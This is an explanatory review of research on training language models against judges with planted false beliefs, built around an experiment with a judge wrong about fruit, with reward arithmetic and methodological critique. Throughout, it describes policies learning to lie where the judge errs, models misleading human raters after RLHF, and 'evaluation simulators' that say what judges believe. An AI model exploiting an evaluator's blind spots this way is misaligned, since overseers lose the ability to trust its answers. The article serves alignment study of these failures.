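# Fine-tuning language models against judges that hold false beliefs

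## What it means to train a model against a mistaken judge

Suppose a language model that judges whether answers to questions are true believes that bananas are green. A second language model, the policy, receives the question "What colour is a banana?" If the policy answers "yellow", the judge marks the answer false and the policy gets no reward. If it answers "green", it gets a reward. Each round of training shifts the policy slightly towards answers that earned reward, so after thousands of rounds it may well say that bananas are green.

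Researchers run these experiments to learn whether that happens, whether the policy still believes that bananas are yellow, and whether its answer is an error or a lie. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues ran an early one in 2023, using questions about fruit. Here, a model "believes" something, roughly, if assuming that it does predicts how it behaves.

### How the judge's verdict reaches the policy

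A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict a vast body of text, from which the policy has already learned the colour of bananas. Fine-tuning is any later, smaller round of training. Developers can use the judge in fine-tuning in two ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the judge filters the training data. The experimenters collect questions with candidate answers, discard the answers the judge rejects, and adjust the policy's weights to make the remaining answers more probable. If "bananas are green" passes the filter, the experimenters train the policy on it, even if the policy would never have generated that sentence itself.

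In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers and the judge scores them. The score may be 0 or 1, or a finer-grained value such as the judge's probability that the answer is true, which Hofstätter and colleagues used. One common procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several answers to the same question and compares each with the rest. Suppose the policy answers the banana question eight times, six times with "yellow" and twice with "green", and the judge gives 1 to each "green" and 0 to each "yellow". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each "green" then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each "yellow" has an advantage of about −0.6, so the update makes "green" more likely.

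If all eight answers had been "yellow", every reward would have equalled the mean and the policy would have learned nothing from the question. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) start from the condition that training can reinforce an error only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Supervised fine-tuning has no such requirement, because the experimenters supply the false answers.

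### Two kinds of wrong verdict, and two kinds of error

A judge commits a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write the rates of these errors as conditional probabilities in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Let r* be the reward a perfect judge would give and r the reward the actual judge gives. The false-positive rate is P(r = 1 | r* = 0), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is P(r = 0 | r* = 1). The judge that believes bananas are green makes both errors on the same question.

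The two rates don't show whether the errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error also depends on other features of the question or answer, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

Take 1,000 questions, 200 of them about fruit, and two judges that each reverse a fifth of their verdicts. One does so by chance. The other is a mistaken judge: it gets every fruit question backwards and everything else right. The average rewards are:

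| Judge and question | Reward for a true answer | Reward for a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random error, fruit | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Random error, other topics | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mistaken judge, fruit | 0 | 1 |
| Mistaken judge, other topics | 1 | 0 |

If the policy's wrong answers are spread evenly across the topics, both judges have a false-positive rate of 20%. A policy that always answers truthfully averages 0.8 with either judge. But a policy that answers falsely about fruit and truthfully about everything else averages 0.68 with the random judge and 1.0 with the mistaken one. All of this policy's wrong answers are about fruit, and the mistaken judge accepts every one, so that judge's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 100% even though the judge hasn't changed.

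Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems and found that moderate random error slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic false positives left the models stuck at a lower accuracy or, with some patterns, drove it to almost zero. Gupta and Joshi report that random error can also lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed. But random error doesn't consistently reward any particular falsehood, so experiments on lying need a judge whose errors are systematic.

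### Truthful, honest, lying, deceiving

A policy is truthful to the extent that what it says is true, and honest if it accurately reports what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses "honest" in this sense. Its running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. If the wind gauge jams and the model has no sign of it, the model may report "no wind" in a gale, which would be honest but untrue.

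A lie is a false statement that the speaker does not believe, so an untruth that the speaker believes is not a lie. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) draws the same distinction between lies and untruths.

Under the definition that Hofstätter and colleagues adopt, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it does not believe itself. "Intentionally" has a formal meaning in this literature. The intuition, as given in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), is that if the outcome the agent wanted were guaranteed anyway, the agent would not mind acting differently. By this test, a policy that says "green" to win approval would be willing to say "yellow" if approval were certain.

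The definition fits the banana case a little awkwardly. The judge believed in green bananas before the policy answered, so the answer cannot have caused that belief. The policy could only cause a different false belief, such as that its answer was truthful, or a false belief in someone who reads the answer later.

### Four routes to the same false answer

Four policies could all say that bananas are green and differ entirely in how they came to say it.

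The simplest possibility is that the model is honestly mistaken. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions a model that gives a wrong answer about an event too recent for its training data. Such a model has no more accurate belief for a deception detector to find. A model is unlikely to make this kind of mistake about the colour of a banana, which is one reason to run the experiments on facts that every model has learned.

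The policy may instead have come to believe the thousands of approved answers about green bananas that it read in training. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, show how hard this is to see from outside. They chose 12 facts on which a model strongly preferred the true version, and trained it on the false version of each in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed the instructions and the accounts before training, leaving only questions and answers.

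Both methods produced models that state the false fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues examined these models with a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to score how true the model takes a statement to be. After training on the coherent account, the probe scored the false version above the true one in most models. After training on the instructed answers, it tended to score the true version higher, even though the models asserted the false one. No judge took part in this study, and a probe is indirect evidence of belief, but the result is enough to show that a model's answers alone don't establish what it believes.

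A model can also act on a claim without believing it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to treat facts in its instructions as things it knew. Sometimes the model wrote that "the provided facts state" something and then used the fact, as it would when following an instruction. The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the source. After that training, the model's failure to mention the source is only weak evidence that it believes the fact, because it was rewarded for leaving the source out.

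Reflex is a third route to false answers. Smith and colleagues discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model is probably responding to a cue as it was trained to, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has got it into the garden before. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. A policy with a fruit reflex would likewise give its false answer whatever the judge knew. That answer is a lie if the policy holds a belief that contradicts it, but it isn't deception, because the policy doesn't intend to make the judge believe something false.

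The remaining kind of lie is one the policy tells because the judge rewards it. For example, the policy believes that bananas are yellow but says "green" because it has learned that the judge approves of that answer. A policy that answers every question with what the judge would believe, instead of what it believes itself, is called an evaluation simulator. An evaluation simulator and an honest policy give the same answer whenever the judge is right and the policy knows the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest policy, even if the feedback during training is perfect.

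Sometimes nobody can tell which route a model took. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. In such cases, a paper that calls a false answer a lie goes beyond its evidence.

### The blind spots of ordinary judges

The worry behind the work is that ordinary training already relies on judges with systematic errors, even though nobody would deploy a judge that believes bananas are green. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model tends to miss whatever the raters tend to miss.

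*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. The experiment did not deliberately introduce any errors for the model to exploit. Raters had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct. RLHF hardly improved the model's answers, but on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On programming problems, where raters had ten minutes each, the corresponding rise was 18.3 percentage points.

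Reward models also make systematic errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models, and all five preferred a flatly stated wrong answer to the same answer with an admission of doubt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the inconsistency in two sets of human ratings leaned in particular directions, and that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting too much. False positives made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 conditions reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

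Several of these blind spots concern how an answer sounds, and few concern a single fact. The judge that is wrong about bananas is a simplified version of a judge with these blind spots.

### Why researchers plant the error

When a judge's blind spot arises naturally, nobody has a full list of the questions it affects, and the right answers to hard questions may be uncertain. If experimenters plant the error themselves, they know which answers are false and which of those the judge will accept. They can also build a clean judge in the same way but without the planted errors, and train a second policy against it to see how the first would have turned out without those errors.

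The clean judge also estimates truthfulness, which is the share of the policy's answers that are true. Judged truthfulness is the share that the mistaken judge labels true, and the judge–truth gap is judged truthfulness minus truthfulness. In the example of 1,000 questions, the policy that answers falsely only about fruit has a truthfulness of 80% and a judged truthfulness of 100%, so the gap is 20 points. Egashira and colleagues track an equivalent pair of numbers, using only tasks where a program can compute the right answer. Lyu and colleagues run a hidden checker alongside the judge. The checker doesn't affect the reward, and it agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses.

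A deliberately planted error may not behave like a natural one. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers that came out of ordinary RLHF. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead studies false positives in a set of automatic tests already in use. Gupta and Joshi record one such case, in which leaky programming tests inflated the reward during training but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. Planted errors are good evidence of what a policy can learn from a mistaken judge, but much weaker evidence of how often policies learn it in practice.

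### The order of the work

The researchers first choose facts that the policy already knows, and other questions that the judge should still answer correctly. They build the mistaken judge either by training it on reversed labels or by synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training it on invented documents that take the false claim for granted. They also build a matching clean judge, and check that the mistaken judge errs on the chosen facts and nowhere else. Before any training, they record the policy's answers about those facts and, as far as they can, its beliefs. They then train one copy of the policy against each judge, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and put new questions to both copies. Both judges mark the answers, which gives truthfulness, judged truthfulness and the gap between them. The researchers compare topics to see whether the policy tells targeted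 falsehoods, meaning that it gives false answers on the facts the judge has wrong but stays truthful on the others. Next, they test the policy's beliefs and intentions to decide which of the false answers are errors, reflexes, lies or deception. Finally, they try to reduce the effect by changing something, such as the judge or the training data, and run the training again.

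## A full example: a judge that is wrong about fruit

The judge that believes bananas are green comes from a real experiment. In the summer of 2023, a team in the AI Safety Hub Labs research programme built a judge that was wrong about fruit, trained language models against it, and measured how often the models then told the truth. The team wanted to see whether a judge's regular mistakes could teach a model to lie even though its trainers were aiming for truthfulness. They published the results that November as *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (Hofstätter, Ward and colleagues, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

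### The passages and the questions

Every question in the experiment comes with a short passage that should contain the answer. One fruit question is which plant family the cherry tree belongs to, and its passage states that cherries are in the rose family, along with almonds, peaches and apricots. The policy only has to read that sentence and either repeat the relevant part or contradict it, so it doesn't need to remember anything about cherries.

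The ordinary questions came from MultiRC, a reading test from *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018). People recruited online wrote about 6,000 questions on 871 paragraphs of news, fiction, school science and other material. Each question has several possible answers, and any number of them may be correct, so a reader has to mark each one true or false separately instead of picking the best. Judges in these experiments do the same task, so the data is easy to reuse.

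Hofstätter and colleagues used a shortened version of the passages and dropped any longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some of the shortened passages no longer contained the answer, so they used GPT-3.5 to filter out questions that had become unanswerable, and GPT-4 when GPT-3.5's output was inconclusive.

GPT-4 also wrote the fruit questions. Each request included five MultiRC items to imitate and specified whether the answers should be true or false. The team chose fruit because there are no popular conspiracy theories about it, so what models learn about it in their original training is mostly true. MultiRC also has almost no fruit questions, so the two groups hardly overlapped. The team named the combined data set Poisoned Apple MultiRC. They call the mistaken judge "poisoned" or "biased", and they call the percentage of fruit questions in the training data the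 degree of "poisoning".

### Two judges from one model

Both judges started as Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights. The team made the clean judge by fine-tuning one copy on the passages, questions and answers with the correct labels. For the other copy, they reversed the label on every fruit item, so it learned to label a correct answer such as "the rose family" false and a wrong answer such as "the palm family" true.

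A judge trained on reversed labels learns to accept answers that the passage contradicts when the question is about fruit, which is closer to a rule than to a particular set of false beliefs. The palm, grass and pine families are all wrong answers to the cherry question, so the judge should accept any of them. A judge that believed bananas were green would reject "bananas are blue", but this one should accept it. A policy can easily find falsehoods that this judge rewards, because most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones.

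The error is also much more thorough than one an ordinary judge is likely to have. Lyu and colleagues have since trained policies against judges that already had flaws, such as accepting a lone "{" as the solution to a math problem.

### Training the policies

The team fine-tuned language models of several sizes as policies, from GPT-Neo-350M, an open model with about 350 million weights, to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a paid OpenAI service. In the runs that used Llama2-7B, the policy and the judge had started out as the same model.

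Supervised fine-tuning trained the policy to reproduce the answers that the mistaken judge accepted. These answers were mostly right for ordinary questions and mostly wrong for fruit questions. GPT-4 had written the wrong fruit answers on request. The policy trained for five epochs with a batch size of 16.

The post's appendix instead describes this selection as keeping the answers with the correct label. The two descriptions are equivalent only if the judge had learned the reversed labels perfectly. If the answers were selected by label, the judge was not directly involved in the supervised runs, and those policies learned from a data set with false answers on one topic.

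For reinforcement learning, the team used only the passages and questions, not the ready-made answers. The policy wrote its own answer, and its reward was the probability that the mistaken judge assigned to the answer being true. This graded reward can guide the policy even when the judge rejects all its answers, because an answer the judge rates 30% likely to be true gets a higher reward than one it rates 10% likely.

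The team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO trains an extra component to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with that prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of other answers to the same question. If the prediction is 0.4 and the judge gives 0.9, the answer scored 0.5 higher than predicted, so the update makes it more likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. With the team's settings, it stopped pushing a token's probability up once that probability reached 1.2 times its value when the policy wrote the answer.

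A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from the original model. It started at 0.05 times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the original model's. At that setting, an answer that had become 20 times as likely would incur a penalty of 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15. Such penalties discourage strange text that happens to score well, but they do little to stop a short, fluent falsehood about cherries, because the reward it can gain may be close to 1.

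Hofstätter and colleagues describe reinforcement learning only for the open models, so the GPT-3.5-Turbo policies seem to have had only supervised fine-tuning. Any difference in results between GPT-3.5-Turbo and a smaller model trained by PPO could therefore come from the model, the training, or both.

### Three measures on one test set

The test set had about 2,800 questions held out from training, half about fruit and half from MultiRC. The clean judge scored each policy's answers for truthfulness, and the mistaken judge scored them for judged truthfulness, which the post calls "evaluated truthfulness". The team measured targeted falsehoods as the rate of false answers on fruit minus the rate on other topics, using the clean judge to determine which answers were false.

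In this invented example, a policy answers 1,400 fruit questions, 280 truthfully and 1,120 falsely, and 1,400 ordinary questions, 1,190 truthfully and 210 falsely. The clean judge is always right. The mistaken judge is wrong about every fruit answer and right about every ordinary one.

- Truthfulness is (280 + 1,190) / 2,800, or 52.5%.
- Judged truthfulness is (1,120 + 1,190) / 2,800, or 82.5%, so the judge–truth gap is 30 points.
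- Targeted falsehoods are 1,120 / 1,400 minus 210 / 1,400, which is 80% minus 15%, or 65 points.

The caption to the team's plot could also mean that they divided both counts by all 2,800 questions. That would give 40% minus 7.5%, or 32.5 points. On a balanced test set, this halves every score. The ranking of policies stays the same, but a perfectly targeted policy would score 50 instead of 100.

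Under the same assumptions, some extreme policies would score as follows.

| Invented policy | Truthfulness | Judged truthfulness | Gap (points) | Targeted falsehoods (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True on everything | 100% | 50% | −50 | 0 |
| False on everything | 0% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| False on fruit only | 50% | 100% | 50 | 100 |
| The policy in the example | 52.5% | 82.5% | 30 | 65 |

A policy that says false things about everything has the same gap as one that says false things only about fruit, because the two judges disagree only about fruit and what the policy says about other topics doesn't affect the gap. The gap alone therefore doesn't show whether a policy has learned where the judge is wrong or has stopped telling the truth altogether.

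### How the share of fruit questions changed the results

The team trained separate policies on data in which fruit made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the questions. They kept the total nearly constant. Reinforcement learning always used 2,679 questions, and the supervised sets broke down roughly like this:

| Share of fruit | Training examples | About fruit | On other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,374 | 0 | 2,374 |
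| 25% | 2,448 | 612 | 1,836 |
| 50% | 2,520 | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| 75% | 2,601 | 1,951 | 650 |
| 100% | 2,680 | 2,680 | 0 |

Judged truthfulness tended to peak at 50% or 75% fruit and to drop again at 100%, because only a mixture can teach the policy to answer falsely about fruit and truthfully about other topics. With no fruit in the training data, the judge's errors never come up, so the policy learns to answer truthfully and is marked wrong on the fruit half of the test. A policy trained only on fruit learns to answer falsely, since it never sees a question on which the judge rewards a true answer.

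The policies trained on fruit alone also answered falsely about other things. Llama2-7B was truthful on 14.83% of the test and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 13.32%. Half the test had nothing to do with fruit, so a policy that stayed truthful on that half would have scored at least 50%. Even if all of Llama2-7B's true answers were on ordinary questions, it got at most 30% of those questions right. By the same arithmetic, its judged truthfulness was at most about 65%, assuming the two judges disagree about every fruit answer and nothing else.

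Hofstätter and colleagues summarise this as lying that generalizes. Whether the answers were lies depends on what the models believed, which the team tested separately with a few examples. The scores themselves show that the policies had learned to contradict passages. It is less surprising that this behaviour would generalize than that dishonesty would, because the training data contained no case in which contradicting the passage was a mistake.

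The best mixture depended on the model. GPT-Neo-2.7B, trained by reinforcement learning, had much higher judged truthfulness with 75% fruit questions than with 25%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did about equally well at 25, 50 and 75%, so about 600 fruit examples worked as well as nearly 2,000. Larger models generally tended to need fewer fruit questions.

Because the total number of questions was fixed, adding fruit questions meant removing ordinary ones. GPT-Neo-2.7B may have improved at 75% because there were more fruit questions, or because they made up a larger share of the training data. Adding fruit questions while keeping the number of ordinary ones constant would have separated these explanations. The drop at 100% depends on the make-up of the test. If only a tenth of the test questions were about fruit, a policy that answered every question falsely would be judged truthful on 10% of them instead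 of 50%.

Later work without a judge has found similar patterns. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Fish dishes made up 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes. On general questions, the models gave no harmful or malicious answers at any share. But GPT-4o trained on 20% fish dishes gave such answers 4.3% of the time to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. The bad behaviour was tied to the topic, as with fruit, but it went well beyond recipes.

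How much bad data it takes seems to vary by subject. *Tall Tales* tested no share of fruit between 0 and 25%, so it can't give a minimum. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also held the size of the data set fixed, at 6,000 examples, and varied the share of incorrect ones. Mild general misbehaviour appeared at 25% when the bad examples were health advice, but only at 75% when they were insecure computer code. An internal feature associated with toxic characters had already become more active at 5%, before the models' answers showed anything wrong. The figures for fruit are therefore a poor guide to how many errors on another subject would affect a policy.

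### Two true examples in the prompt

The team also put two worked examples before each test question. One asked how many banks a company had gained in a takeover, and the other asked which character in a story calls itself Number 13. Both examples gave the correct answer, and neither was about fruit.

The models became more truthful, including on fruit questions. Among those trained on fruit alone, Llama2-7B went from 14.83% to 47.65% truthful on a test of 2,800 questions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 13.32% to 26.55%. The models' weights hadn't changed between the two measurements, so the training can't have destroyed their ability to find the right answer in a passage.

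Why the examples helped is less clear. They may have signalled that true answers were wanted. They also made the prompt longer and gave it a format unlike any in the fine-tuning data, and a habit learned on one kind of prompt may be weaker on another. Testing two false examples, or two examples in the same layout without answers, would have helped distinguish these explanations. Even with the examples, both models still gave false answers to more than half the questions.

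### Near-duplicates, and a new set of test questions

After training several models, the team noticed that many of GPT-4's fruit questions were very similar, so some test questions closely resembled training questions. A policy could have scored well on these by remembering the answers it had been trained to give.

They replaced the fruit questions in the test with new ones that did not appear in the training data, had GPT-4 expand each into a full item, and reran the evaluation on all the relevant models. To look for repeats within the new set, they converted each passage and question into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, sorted the items into 20 clusters and read through each cluster. They did not change the training data, so the policies had seen less variety than you would expect from the number of examples.

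This deals with memorized answers, but the new questions still came from GPT-4 and had the same form as the old ones, so a policy in the fruit experiment could have learned to handle only GPT-4's fruit questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report a possible example of such narrow learning in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They trained a model on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test called MuSR, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which it had never seen in any form. Its score on a related test stayed flat, although the model was close to guessing on that test to begin with. Fruit questions from another source, such as a school textbook, would show whether the false answers extend to the subject as a whole.

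One team member checked the quality of 100 generated items with true answers and 100 with false ones. The results were:

| Check | Items with true answers | Items with false answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question was the kind they had asked for | 98% | 94% |
| The passage was accurate and the label correct | 95% | 98% |
| The passage gave one clear answer | 96% | 83% |

These are good figures for generated data, apart from the 17% of false-answer items that were ambiguous. If a passage doesn't settle the question, neither judge's verdict on an answer means much. The check seems to cover only the new test questions. If any labels in the training data were wrong, reversing them for the mistaken judge would have made them right.

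### Fruit was not the only difference

The two halves of the test differ in more than subject. People wrote the MultiRC questions and GPT-4 wrote the fruit questions. Khashabi and colleagues threw out any question that a reader could answer from a single sentence, and asked their writers for wrong answers that would be hard to rule out. The cherry question takes one sentence to answer. (Some of the shortened MultiRC items may be just as easy: one that Hofstätter and colleagues present as typical asks how old a girl called Emma was when she moved to the United States, and the first sentence of the passage gives her age.)

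This leaves two problems. First, if the ordinary questions are harder, a policy will get more of them wrong through poor reading, which lowers its score for targeted falsehoods and could make it look less targeted than it is. Second, the mistaken judge and the policies may have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing instead of fruit, and the results would look the same either way. A third group of questions, written by GPT-4 about another subject such as furniture and given correct labels, would have distinguished between these two explanations. If the policy answered falsely about furniture too, its falsehoods would not be targeted at fruit.

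Because the passage states the fact, missing knowledge can't explain a false answer. The team could also change the passage and see whether the answer changed, which was the basis of their test of belief. But including the passages affects what the experiment tests. A policy that contradicts a passage about cherries has not necessarily learned to say false things about cherries when there is no passage, and most people who ask a chatbot about cherries don't provide one.

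### A clean judge that makes mistakes

The post's stated standard for truthfulness is human evaluation, but in practice the clean judge, a fine-tuned Llama2-7B, graded the answers. The post doesn't report how often that judge was right.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what a judge's mistakes do to a measured score. If θ is the true share of correct answers, a is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and b is the share of right answers it accepts, the expected score is

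bθ + a(1 − θ).

In their example, a is 0.3 and b is 0.9. A model with no correct answers would then score 30%. The judge overstates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%.

The clean judge can't have been that lenient, at least with the policies trained on fruit alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 13.32%, and no policy can score below a as long as the judge accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. So the judge accepted at most about 13% of that policy's wrong answers.

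Smaller errors would still have changed the results. Suppose the judge accepted 10% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones. Llama2-7B's true score would then be (0.1483 − 0.10) / 0.85, or about 6%, rising to about 44% with the two examples in the prompt. The improvement would be 39 points instead of 33. Errors of this kind make the effect look smaller than it is, so they don't undermine the main finding.

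That calculation assumes that the judge errs at the same rate on every policy and every topic, which nobody checked. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from answers that people have also marked. With the judge in their example, a measured score of 30% and a very large test set, about 200 such answers are enough to place the true score within a range of 10 points. A team repeating the fruit experiment would want a sample of human-marked answers for each topic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected scores, and comparisons between models based on them, can become much less reliable as the judge gets worse.

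Correcting the gap, by any method, would not reveal errors that the two judges share. Both began as the same model and learned from the same ordinary questions, so they probably make some of the same mistakes on those questions. A policy rewarded by the mistaken judge could learn to exploit these mistakes too, and the clean judge would count the resulting answers as true. A clean judge built from a different base model would be more likely to catch them, and having people mark a sample of the answers would be better still.

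The post gives most of its results only as plots, including judged truthfulness and targeted falsehoods for every model, so small differences are hard to assess. It also doesn't report repeated training runs. In a later experiment with insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained three to six copies of a model on each data mixture. On some questions, bad answers became less common as the share of bad data grew, even though they became more common on average across all questions, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance. With only one run per mixture, it would be hard to tell a reversal like that from chance.

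For each policy, the team also reported the saved version with the lowest "test loss", meaning the best result on held-out data by the measure used in training. If that data included the questions behind the published scores, choosing versions this way would have favoured policies that happened to suit those questions. Using a separate set of questions to choose the version would remove this doubt with little extra work.

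## When false answers earn more reward than true ones

The fruit experiment used the same mistaken judge for every mixture of questions, but the policies behaved very differently depending on the mixture. This is partly because the mixture determines which way of answering earns the most reward.

### Three policies and their average reward

Let q be the share of training questions that concern facts the judge has wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the answers it believes and 10% of the answers it doesn't, and an accepted answer earns a reward of 1. A policy that always tells the truth earns an average of 0.9 on questions where the judge is right and 0.1 on questions where it is wrong, for an overall average of 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q, or 0.9 − 0.8q. A policy that always answers falsely averages 0.1 + 0.8q. A policy that answers falsely only where the judge is wrong always says what the judge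 believes, so it averages 0.9 whatever q is.

| Policy | Average reward | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 0.9 − 0.8q | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always false | 0.1 + 0.8q | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| False only on the affected facts | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

These figures assume that the judge believes any false answer it hears on the affected facts, as one trained on reversed labels should.

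The third policy earns 0.8q more reward on average than the truthful one. If the judge were wrong about 1% of the questions, the advantage would be 0.008, too small to notice on a plot of average reward. But on each affected question, the false answer would still earn 0.8 more than the true one. GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same question, so the push towards falsehood on those questions is just as strong when they are rare. A more lenient judge would weaken the push. If it accepted 80% of the answers it didn't believe, the difference in reward would shrink from 0.8 to 0.1.

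### A policy that cannot tell the questions apart

The third policy has to recognise which questions are affected. Suppose a policy can't, and gives false answers to a fraction f of all questions regardless of topic. Its average reward is

0.9 − 0.8q + 1.6f(q − 0.5).

The best such policy always tells the truth when q is below 0.5, because every increase in f then lowers the reward, and always answers falsely when q is above 0.5. Training against the same judge therefore makes this policy truthful at q = 0.25 and makes it answer everything falsely at q = 0.75.

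Most policies will be somewhere in between. Suppose a policy detects a cue, such as the word "cherry", that appears in a share h of the affected questions and a share a of the others. If the policy answers falsely whenever the cue appears and truthfully otherwise, its average reward changes by 0.8[qh − (1 − q)a]. The reward increases only if h/a is greater than (1 − q)/q. At q = 0.25, the cue must be more than three times as common among affected questions as among the rest, and at q = 0.01, more than 99 times as common. A policy therefore gains from exploiting rare errors only if it can identify the affected questions precisely.

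The calculation is symmetrical around one half, so it doesn't explain why GPT-Neo-2.7B did much better with 75% fruit questions than with 25%. It leaves out the policy's initial behavior, and a policy that started out mostly truthful might need more fruit questions to change.

### Why random flips leave the truth ahead

If a judge has no false beliefs but reverses each verdict with probability e, a true answer earns 1 − e on average and a false one earns e. The true answer therefore earns more whenever e is below 0.5. At e = 0.4, for example, it earns 0.6 and the false one earns 0.4. This holds for every topic, so the policy has no cue to where a false answer would earn more.

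The two kinds of error need not be equally common. Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward under random error as

E[r | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*,

where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate, ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate, and r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.4, a wrong answer earns 0.3 and a right one 0.6. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, so the constant ρ⁺ drops out and the policy learns only from the difference, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

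Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J does over the course of training. They treat the probability p of a wrong answer to a question as a quantity that changes smoothly, and derive

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero they take over, and at exactly zero the policy has no reason to move either way. In this model, random error that leaves J positive changes only how long the policy takes to become accurate.

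For the mistaken judge in the table, J is 0.8 on ordinary questions and −0.8 on the affected ones. Its average over a training set with q = 0.25 is 0.4, the same as for a judge that flips 30% of its verdicts at random. A policy should respond to this average unless it can tell the two kinds of question apart, in which case it will move towards the truth on ordinary questions and away from it on the affected ones. This fits the training runs of Egashira and colleagues, where the pattern of errors mattered more than the rate.

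This argument depends on the policy maximising reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the answers the judge accepts. Suppose a question has one true candidate answer and three false ones, and the judge flips a fifth of its verdicts at random. On average it accepts 0.8 true answers and 0.6 false ones, so a policy that copies those proportions will answer falsely 43% of the time, even though the true answer is still its most likely one.

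Language models may do slightly better than copy the mix of right and wrong answers in their training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights assigned the right solution 59% of the total probability it gave to that solution and all the errors that could have been generated. Copying would have given 50%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was about 49%. One false rule of a different design left the right solution with a small advantage, so consistency may not be the only property that matters.

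### A diagram of the policy and its judge

The table compares three policies picked in advance. Friedl and colleagues ask which of all possible policies is best, and whether it is honest. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which variables depend on which others. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward. An arrow into a square means that the agent sees that information before it decides.

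In a diagram of the cherry question, one circle, Y, is the plant family that cherries really belong to. Y has an arrow to the passage, because the passage reports it. The passage and the question both have arrows to a square, D, which is the policy's answer. Another circle, E, is the answer the judge thinks is right. D and E both have arrows to the reward, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Y has no arrow to the reward, so the truth can affect the reward only through what the judge believes about it.

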